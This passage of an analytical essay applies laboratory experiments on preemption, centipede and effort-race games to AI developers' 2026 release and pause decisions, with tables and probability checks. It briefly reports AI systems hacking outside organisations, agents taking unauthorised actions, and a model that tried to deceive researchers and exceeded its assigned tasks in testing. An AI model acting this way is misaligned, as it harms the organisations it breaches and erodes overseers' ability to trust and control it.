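More rivals also make people less patient. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had groups of different sizes play a prisoner's dilemma in continuous time. Adding players usually changes the payoffs too, so to isolate the effect of group size they held constant what a player earned when everyone cooperated, when everyone defected, and when a single player deviated from the rest. Cooperation still fell as groups grew. They attribute this to greater strategic uncertainty, since a player in a larger group has more people to worry about. Friedman and Oprea found high rates of cooperation in continuous time among pairs, and a market with many competitors may not reach those rates.

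In a systematic review of centipede experiments, Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) list the number of players, repetition, team decisions, the size of the gain from passing and the risk involved among the strongest influences on how long people pass. They think concern for others best explains why people pass at all. This explanation fits the chess players who gave up $64 at the last move, but it isn't needed to explain passing at move 1, which paid more than ten times as much as taking.

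### Personal traits and familiarity

People may also differ in how well they time their moves. Grossklags and Reitter studied this in *How Task Familiarity and Cognitive Predispositions Impact Behavior in a Security Game* (2014), using FlipIt, a simple model of computer security. Two players compete for a resource that earns points for whoever holds it. Either can seize it at any moment by paying a fixed cost, but a player who already holds it wastes the payment. Neither can see who holds it without making a move.

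In FlipIt, a player does best to move just after a rival, whereas in the usual preemption game the aim is to move just before. If the rival seizes the resource every three seconds, a player who responds half a second after each seizure holds it for five sixths of the time. A player who moves half a second before each seizure pays just as much but holds it for only one sixth. Playing well therefore depends on working out the rival's rhythm.

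The 456 participants, recruited online, played six 20-second rounds against a computer that moved at regular intervals of one to five seconds. The interval changed from round to round, and the instructions didn't say that the opponent was a computer. Some participants could see a timeline of past moves, while others saw only the result of their latest successful move and had to judge the rhythm from memory. Before playing, they all filled in questionnaires about how willing they were to take risks and how much they enjoyed thinking hard.

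Participants earned about 11 cents a round and did better with practice. In Grossklags and Reitter's regression, the improvement shrinks with age. A typical 30-year-old improved by about 0.4 cents a round, or 2 cents over the whole session, which agrees with the charts. The estimate is about 0.6 cents a round for 20-year-olds and about 0.1 for 50-year-olds. Grossklags and Reitter report an improvement of about 2 cents a round, but that figure leaves out the effect of age.

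Participants who enjoyed hard thinking earned slightly more. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on this trait earned 0.8 cents more a round if their attitude to risk was close to average, and about 0.3 cents more if it differed from the average by a typical amount. Without the timeline, this advantage seemed to appear only after a few rounds, but the evidence for the delay is weak. Willingness to take risks had no overall effect on earnings.

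These effects are small compared with the effect of the opponent in the chess experiments or of the reaction lag in Calford and Oprea's. But the sample was younger than the general population, the sums were tiny, and two minutes of play left little time for differences in skill to show. The computer also never adapted, so the game tested how well people estimate a rhythm rather than anticipate a thinking rival.

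### Races won by effort

In every game so far, players chose when to act. Many real races instead have a long series of steps, and competitors decide at each one how much effort to make. The first to finish wins, so the timing results from their effort.

Suppose Ann and Ben are racing to develop a product worth $100, and the first to complete two steps wins the full amount. At each step, both choose how much to spend, and each one's chance of completing the step first equals their share of the total spending. If Ann spends $30 and Ben spends $10, she has a 75% chance. Neither gets back the money they spend.

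We can solve this by working backward from the end. If each side needs one more step, both should spend $25. Each then has an even chance of winning $100, so each expects to gain $25 after costs.

Now suppose Ann is one step ahead. If she completes the next step she gets $100, and if Ben does, she is in the tied position worth $25, so she has $75 at stake. Ben has only $25 at stake, because winning the step would just bring him level. Ann should therefore spend about three times as much as Ben.

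| Position | Ann spends | Ben spends | Ann's chance of winning the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $16.41 | $16.41 | 50% |
| Ann one step ahead | $14.06 | $4.69 | 87.5% |
| Level, one step each to go | $25.00 | $25.00 | 50% |

A single step therefore changes the race a great deal. Ben nearly gives up, and Ann can ease off slightly and still be the strong favourite. If Ben catches up, both spend more than at any other point.

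Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached similar conclusions in 1987 for a more general patent race, in which progress is uncertain and investing more raises the chance of advancing. In their model, the leader invests more than the follower, and both invest more as the gap closes. Daniel Zizzo tested a version of the model in *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002) and found only limited support. In particular, leaders did not reliably invest more than followers.

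This result would occur if people adjusted their spending too little when they were ahead or behind. In the example, a leader and a follower who both stayed near their opening $16 would spend similar amounts. Followers who don't give up make the race more expensive for everyone and win more often than theory predicts. If Ben matched Ann's $14.06 when he was a step behind, he would catch up half the time instead of a quarter.

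Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races*, studied a race with no finishing line, in which firms can keep earning prizes as they advance. In theory, small changes in the conditions determine whether the firms stay level or one gains a permanent lead. The subjects' behaviour was much less sensitive to these changes than the theory predicts. In most versions, one side gained a lasting lead, and investment was highest when the rivals were close together.

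The second experiment supports the prediction that close races are the most intense, while the first gives less reason to think that a leader will outspend a follower. Both experiments studied individuals in a laboratory. In a simpler, one-round contest, where spending buys a share of the chance to win as in the example, Kugler and colleagues report that teams overspent less than individuals.

### What nobody has separated

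The table shows how the differences that researchers have tested in games of stopping or taking affect timing.

| Difference | Game | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chess expertise | Centipede | Much earlier in one study, none in the other |
| Teams of three | Centipede | Earlier |
| Higher stakes | Centipede, repeated | Earlier |
| Nothing for the loser | Centipede, repeated | Earlier |
| More players | Continuous-time prisoner's dilemma | Less cooperation |

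Almost all of this evidence comes from games in which the equilibrium is to act at once or never cooperate. In the centipede game, stopping earlier is both closer to the equilibrium and hastier, so we can't tell from these results whether teams and high stakes make people reason better or only make them more afraid of being second.

The clock game could separate the two explanations, because its equilibrium requires patience. Individual students probably sold somewhat too early when the window was long. Teams should wait longer than those students did if they reason better, but sell sooner if they are mainly more suspicious of their rivals. Raising the pay tenfold would similarly test the effect of stakes. Nobody appears to have run either experiment, or to have had teams play the preemption game with private costs.

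Practical expertise is another gap in the research. Chess players are experts at reasoning about games, but a manager who has launched ten products has different experience, which might matter more for judging when rivals will move. Researchers have had chief executives play trust games in the laboratory, but apparently not timing games.

The length of the game may matter most. Students in Calford and Oprea's game were more patient when the period was longer, but even the longest period lasted under five minutes. A race that lasts months gives people time to consult others and recover from a moment of anxiety, which could make them more patient still. But it also gives them time to grow suspicious of a silent rival, and an experiment that lasts one afternoon can't show which effect would be stronger.

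## What the experiments predict for AI developers

Companies that build AI systems run races that last for months. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google each release several models a year. Before each release they must choose between launching now and spending longer on testing and improvement, while a rival may launch first. This looks like a preemption game, so it is tempting to read a forecast straight off the laboratory results. The forecast follows only if three premises are true:

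1. People in the laboratory acted in a certain way under certain conditions.
2. AI companies face the same conditions.
3. The people who run AI companies respond to those conditions as the subjects did.

In the preemption experiment, the median student took the prize at 66 or 67 points in a group of three and at 80 to 87 points alone. This supports the premise that people act sooner in this game when they have rivals. The experiment predicts that AI companies also release models sooner because of competition, but only if two other premises hold, and it can't support either. The first is that AI companies face a similar game, which depends on how they earn money and what they can see of each other. The second is that the people making their decisions behave like the students. The evidence for that is thin, since two groups of chess players behaved in opposite ways in the same centipede game.

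The third premise is more reliable for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Students usually adjusted their timing in the right direction, but often by too little, and the amount varied from game to game. So it is reasonable to forecast that rivals will make companies hastier, but not that they will make companies give up a fifth of the prize.

### Where the match holds and where it fails

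| In the game | For an AI company | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | Customers, revenue and a reputation for having the best model | Poor, because several companies earn a share |
| Growth of the prize during the wait | Better abilities, more safety tests, stronger safeguards | Good |
| Cost of waiting | A rival releases first | Good, but nobody knows the size of the cost |
| Move that everyone sees | Public release | Good |
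| Move that nobody sees | Use of a new model inside the company, for instance to build the next one | Good |
| Private cost or signal | The company's own training results and safety tests | Fair, because news leaks and companies publish some results |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a rough idea of how much a developer loses by waiting. In November 2026 he announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called this "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

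Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though they had been trading for less than two weeks and a one-day rise can have many causes.

Developers' hidden moves may matter more than their visible ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Rivals can't see a company using a new model this way, so the situation resembles a silent duel.

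The experiments differ most clearly from AI development in the prize. In the preemption experiment the losers got nothing, whereas a company that releases second can still sell its model, perhaps at a lower price. This should make companies less hasty than the students. Consistent with this, students in Calford and Oprea's stepped-time games entered later when being alone in the market paid less.

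Rivals also learn from a release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. They can train on the outputs of American models, copy proven American methods, and read what American companies publish. The article estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. Waiting to release can therefore slow rivals down too, unlike in the experiments, where waiting gave rivals more time.

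Companies also face the same rivals repeatedly, while the students mostly faced new, anonymous partners. Repetition should make patience easier, because a company that rushes today can expect the others to rush next time. But a company has no reason to worry about retaliation if it thinks the first AI able to build its own successors will decide the contest.

AI developers can also talk to each other, which most of the experiments didn't let players do. In *Preventive Wars*, messages between players reduced the number of wars. AI executives publish essays and pledges, but they can't simply agree on release dates. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

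The most serious mismatch is that an AI accident can harm people outside the race. In the experiments, a student who moved too early lost a few cents. Suppose that releasing a month early would take $50 million of sales from a company's rivals, but the shorter testing would add a 1% chance of an accident costing $10 billion. If the company would bear $2 billion of the damage, its expected loss is $20 million, so it releases early. The total expected loss is $100 million, and the $50 million of sales is only a transfer between companies.

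The accidents of 2026 fit this pattern of harm to outsiders. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several. OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Claude hacked three organisations that Anthropic did not name. Google's Gemini broke into three companies, and Meta's Muse broke into another. The Google and Meta cases happened during tests, before anyone had to decide on a release date.

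### People playing at an AI race

At least one experiment has had people play a game modelled on AI development and presented as a technology race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them up and told each to play a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs.

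In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, or the two players split them if they tied.

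Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. The payoffs for a nine-round race work out as follows:

| Choices | Average earnings, 10% maximum risk | Average earnings, 90% maximum risk |
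|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 99 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 7 |
| Always Safe, against a rival who is always Unsafe | 5 | 5 |

Playing Unsafe for one round is enough to take the whole prize from a rival who plays Safe, much as launching a month early was in the launch example. A pair that races throughout loses almost everything it could have earned when the maximum is 90%, and nothing when it is 10%.

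Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the results supported neither. On average, players chose Unsafe almost as often with a 90% maximum as with a 60% one, and players who accepted more risk in a separate test did not choose Unsafe more often. The researchers added the 10% treatment later.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to roughly 65%.

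The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of past behaviour, because a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting these patterns as causal.

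Players in this game chose how fast to go, not when to stop, so it resembles the races won by effort more than the timing games. It also places the risk on the player who takes it, which leaves out accidents that hurt others. But it is the closest thing to a direct test, and its results suggest that people match a rival's recklessness.

Another source of evidence is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which players act as leaders of the United States and China and executives of developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), it began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and was run as a more structured game from 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's designers found that a race usually emerges between the companies, which tend to stress safety when they talk to governments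 but often give it less weight internally.

That warning is plausible, but much of the result comes from how the game is set up. All the players start out trying to develop radically transformative AI, so the game shows how people behave once they believe they are in a race. It doesn't show how they would behave with a different prize or number of rivals, both of which the laboratory experiments vary.

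### More rivals and lower standards

The preemption experiment predicts that a company with more rivals will accept a lower threshold for release. For an AI company, that threshold corresponds to the level of ability and safety a model must reach before launch. Anderson and colleagues compared one player with three, and Martínez-Martínez and Normann found that cooperation fell as groups grew.

A 2026 change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable, fits the experimental results well. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition, which a company with no rivals would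 not need, makes the standard depend on how close competitors are, which is also how the presence of rivals affected students' thresholds.

Later in the year, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI held things back:

| Reported in | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training | Two weeks |
| September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
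| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, with a successor nearly two months later |
| November | Anthropic | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

The first two pauses, which Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*, both followed incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the third case. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, but in internal tests it reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

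OpenAI gave a milder account. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

These delays show that competition has not pushed standards to the minimum. They are still consistent with the prediction, which is only that companies with rivals wait less than companies without them. Without rivals, OpenAI might have held its model back for six months. There is no company without rivals to compare it with. In theory, the effect of each additional rival shrinks quickly, so once several strong companies are competing, another one would change little.

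Faster progress makes the record harder to interpret, because it lets companies release more often without lowering their standards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated from Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. To detect a falling standard, a researcher would need to know what test results each company required before each launch.

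The experiment also left out the worst case, because nobody in it could race at a loss. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a theoretical paper from 2026, models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as people. In the model, each company expects to gain from building AGI if there are few enough competitors, but above a critical number of companies, they race even though they expect building it to do them more harm than good.

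Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies can also compete on safety, partly because people choose where to work on that basis. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and writes that those companies then take more interest in the practice. The students in the experiments could compete only on speed, so the results neither support nor contradict his argument.

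Amodei admits that a company has more influence over others when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also argues that a company that races to lead on safety gives others a reason to race.

### Whether one release brings on another

When players in the clock game could see the first sale, the second came about two seconds later, compared with about twelve seconds when sales were hidden. If AI companies behave the same way, one company's release should lead its rivals to release sooner.

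Several launches in 2026 came close together. LeMagIT's *GPT-5.3 Codex vs Claude Opus 4.6* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI released these two models 20 minutes apart on 5 February. InformatiqueNews' *GPT-5.3-Codex et Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) suggested that the timing may not have been a coincidence.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both companies launched again on 22 September, and *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) presented those launches as a move and a reply.

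Companies that release models often will sometimes launch on the same day by chance. The table shows how often Anthropic and OpenAI would have done so if each had chosen its release days independently and at random between January and November 2026. That period had about 230 working days. It had about 140 if we count only Tuesdays to Thursdays, because all the dates above fell on those days.

| Releases by each company | Possible launch days | Shared days expected | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
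|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 230 | 0.16 | 15% | 1% |
| 6 | 140 | 0.26 | 23% | 2% |
| 12 | 230 | 0.63 | 48% | 12% |
| 12 | 140 | 1.03 | 67% | 27% |

The same-day releases are weak evidence of a rush. Two shared days would be strong evidence against pure chance if each company had six releases, but that count is plausible only for the most important models, and OpenAI's two releases on 22 September were cheaper ones. Without them there is one shared day, which would happen by chance 15% to 23% of the time. If cheaper models are counted, 12 releases each is more realistic, and two shared days would happen by chance 12% to 27% of the time.

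The launches of 1 and 3 September are even weaker evidence. If each developer made 12 releases, chance alone would produce about three pairs within two working days of each other, or about 0.8 if each made six.

The 20-minute gap in February is harder to attribute to chance. If both companies launched at random times in an eight-hour day, two launches on the same day would fall within 20 minutes of each other about 8% of the time. If both preferred the same two hours, the figure would be about 31%. After accounting for the chance that the companies launch on the same day, the probability of such a pair during the eleven months is 1% to 8% with six releases each and 5% to 27% with twelve. These figures are too low in one respect, because the gap attracted attention only after it had happened.

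If one company did react in February, it could only have moved a launch it had already prepared. LeMagIT noted that the document Anthropic published about Opus 4.6 ran to 212 pages, too long to write in 20 minutes. Traders in clock games, by contrast, could sell without preparation. A developer can respond to a rival's release by launching a finished model days or weeks early, but it can't do this with a model still in training.

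A hurried launch might also show in the product. GPT-5.3-Codex was not yet available through OpenAI's API on the day of its release, which could reflect either haste or caution. InformatiqueNews reported that OpenAI had classed the model as its first with high capability in cybersecurity and was taking extra precautions.

The companies may also respond to the same events instead of to each other. They sell to the same customers, and LeMagIT described the February launches as part of a quarterly battle between them. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the day after that, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan repost and a weak source. The date of a stock-market debut is known in advance, so launches could cluster around it even if no company reacted to another's release.

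Knowing AI companies' planned release dates would help to separate a rush from a common cause. In the twenty-step duel, Ruffle and Volij knew when each student had planned to fire, even if the student never got the chance. AI companies usually keep such plans secret, but one became public in 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and didn't, although Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in late September. A rush would have moved the release earlier.

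Anthropic also did not follow its rivals in November. Freedom Bunker reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, yet Anthropic paused new frontier releases until it could better detect misuse. These cases show that a visible release doesn't always set off a rush. They are weak evidence of how often it does, because the press is more likely to report a cancelled launch than one quietly brought forward by a week.

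There is a reason to expect AI developers to rush less than traders did in the clock game. When a trader sold, the others learned that the asset was overpriced, and one fewer of them could sell at the high price. When a developer releases a model, its rivals learn how good it is, but the release doesn't use up a limited number of places in the market.

### Promises made in advance

Kang's students waited longer when they fixed a selling time at the start of a round than when they decided during the round. This suggests a company will wait longer if it writes its rules for waiting before a model exists than if it decides once the model is finished and a rival is about to launch.

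Anthropic's original pause pledge was such a rule, and the company rewrote it. That doesn't show that commitments fail to lengthen waits. In Kang's committed rounds, the computer held students to their choices, whereas a pledge that a company can rewrite is closer to a statement of intent.

The delays later in 2026 came mostly from decisions made at the time, after an incident or a worrying test. The laboratory result gives no reason to expect this, because a student waiting in a live round learned only that the market was still open, which was no reason to change the plan. OpenAI, while it waited, learned how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved. A binding promise in August to launch in October would have forced it to release the model then, so deciding live made the wait longer.

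Committing to a condition avoids this problem, because the company can still use what it learns. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. The teams would have to meet the criteria even if a rival launched in the meantime, unless managers changed the criteria.

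Anthropic's newer rules are closer to a fixed delay. Freedom Bunker reports that when a newly trained model advances the frontier, the company now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. By the standard of the laboratory studies, they are live decisions because the company can reverse them.

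Amodei wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. This would be much closer to the computer in Kang's experiment, because the company could not change its mind. The proposed wait is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic chose, but a law would also bind its American rivals, which may explain the difference better than commitment does. Kang's students committed while their opponents, the patient computers, behaved the same way in both versions. Testing the effect of commitment alone on AI companies would require a company that bound itself while its rivals stayed free.

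Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to handing enforcement to a regulator. Quoted by Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam argues that Amodei's plan has no safeguard against a bad regulator, and that rules aimed at the largest companies would let those companies shape the rules and keep newcomers out. The laboratory results don't help with this problem, because an experimenter's computer has no interests of its own.

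### Seeing what rivals do

Calford and Oprea's students entered the market immediately when they could respond only every four seconds, but waited for 39% of the period when the clock stopped to let them respond to a rival's entry. Friedman and Oprea's pairs cooperated 89% of the time in continuous play and 25% when play was divided into eight steps. If AI companies could see each other's moves quickly and reliably, and respond in a way that removed the first mover's gain, they should find it easier to hold back.

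The companies and their staff have described the obstacle in similar terms. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, worried that governments might tolerate catastrophic risks for fear of falling behind.

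No such tools were in place in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from technology, asked all AI companies to pause training for six months. As Lawfare notes, no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

Restraint should be easier to sustain for public releases than for training. Releases are easy to see, and a company with a finished model can respond within a day, whereas training and internal use are hidden and take far longer to respond to. A company that discovered a rival had secretly started training six weeks ago couldn't recover those weeks by starting at once. With leads of only a few months, that delay is a much larger share of the race than the 6.7% at which students in stepped time stopped waiting altogether.

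In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down.

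Amodei's September essay proposed one way to provide the proof. Each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check safety practices and report incidents. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026). By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

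Ten days after the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models. Neither had promised to stop releasing them, though Campbell (2026) remarked in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* that they were supposed to be slowing down. Amodei had defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, with outsiders to confirm it, and had said that it did not mean halting training or technical progress.

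There is little evidence so far that observation produces restraint. The summer pauses came before the evaluators started work, so the evaluators can't have caused them. The six-week delay came afterwards, but Anthropic acted alone, and Amodei said the delay was meant to meet a higher safety standard. OpenAI had released a new model less than two weeks earlier. Nothing in 2026 has yet resembled the experiments in which two students each waited because they knew the other was waiting.

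In the AI-race experiment, players often chose Unsafe even though they could see the rival's last choice, progress, earnings and risk after every round, so observation may not be enough to prevent unsafe choices. One reason is that, from the fifth round on, there was a 20% chance that the race would end before the rival could respond to an Unsafe choice. In a race of about nine rounds, with both players level and choosing Safe until then, a player who switched to Unsafe would gain about 11 units on average and lose about 7 through added risk, even with a maximum risk of 90%.

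The students in frozen time saw the entry itself immediately and had five seconds to match it. The planned evaluators would respond more slowly. They would check a company's conduct and report incidents, and a rival may hear about a problem weeks later.

The information evaluators publish can also affect how fast rivals race. METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rivals could learn a good deal from this about how quickly they might fall behind, but nothing about whether Anthropic was showing restraint. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent model, public knowledge of progress speeds up the race. Evaluators could give rivals a reason to wait, and no added reason to hurry, by confirming that a company has paused but not revealing how far it has got.
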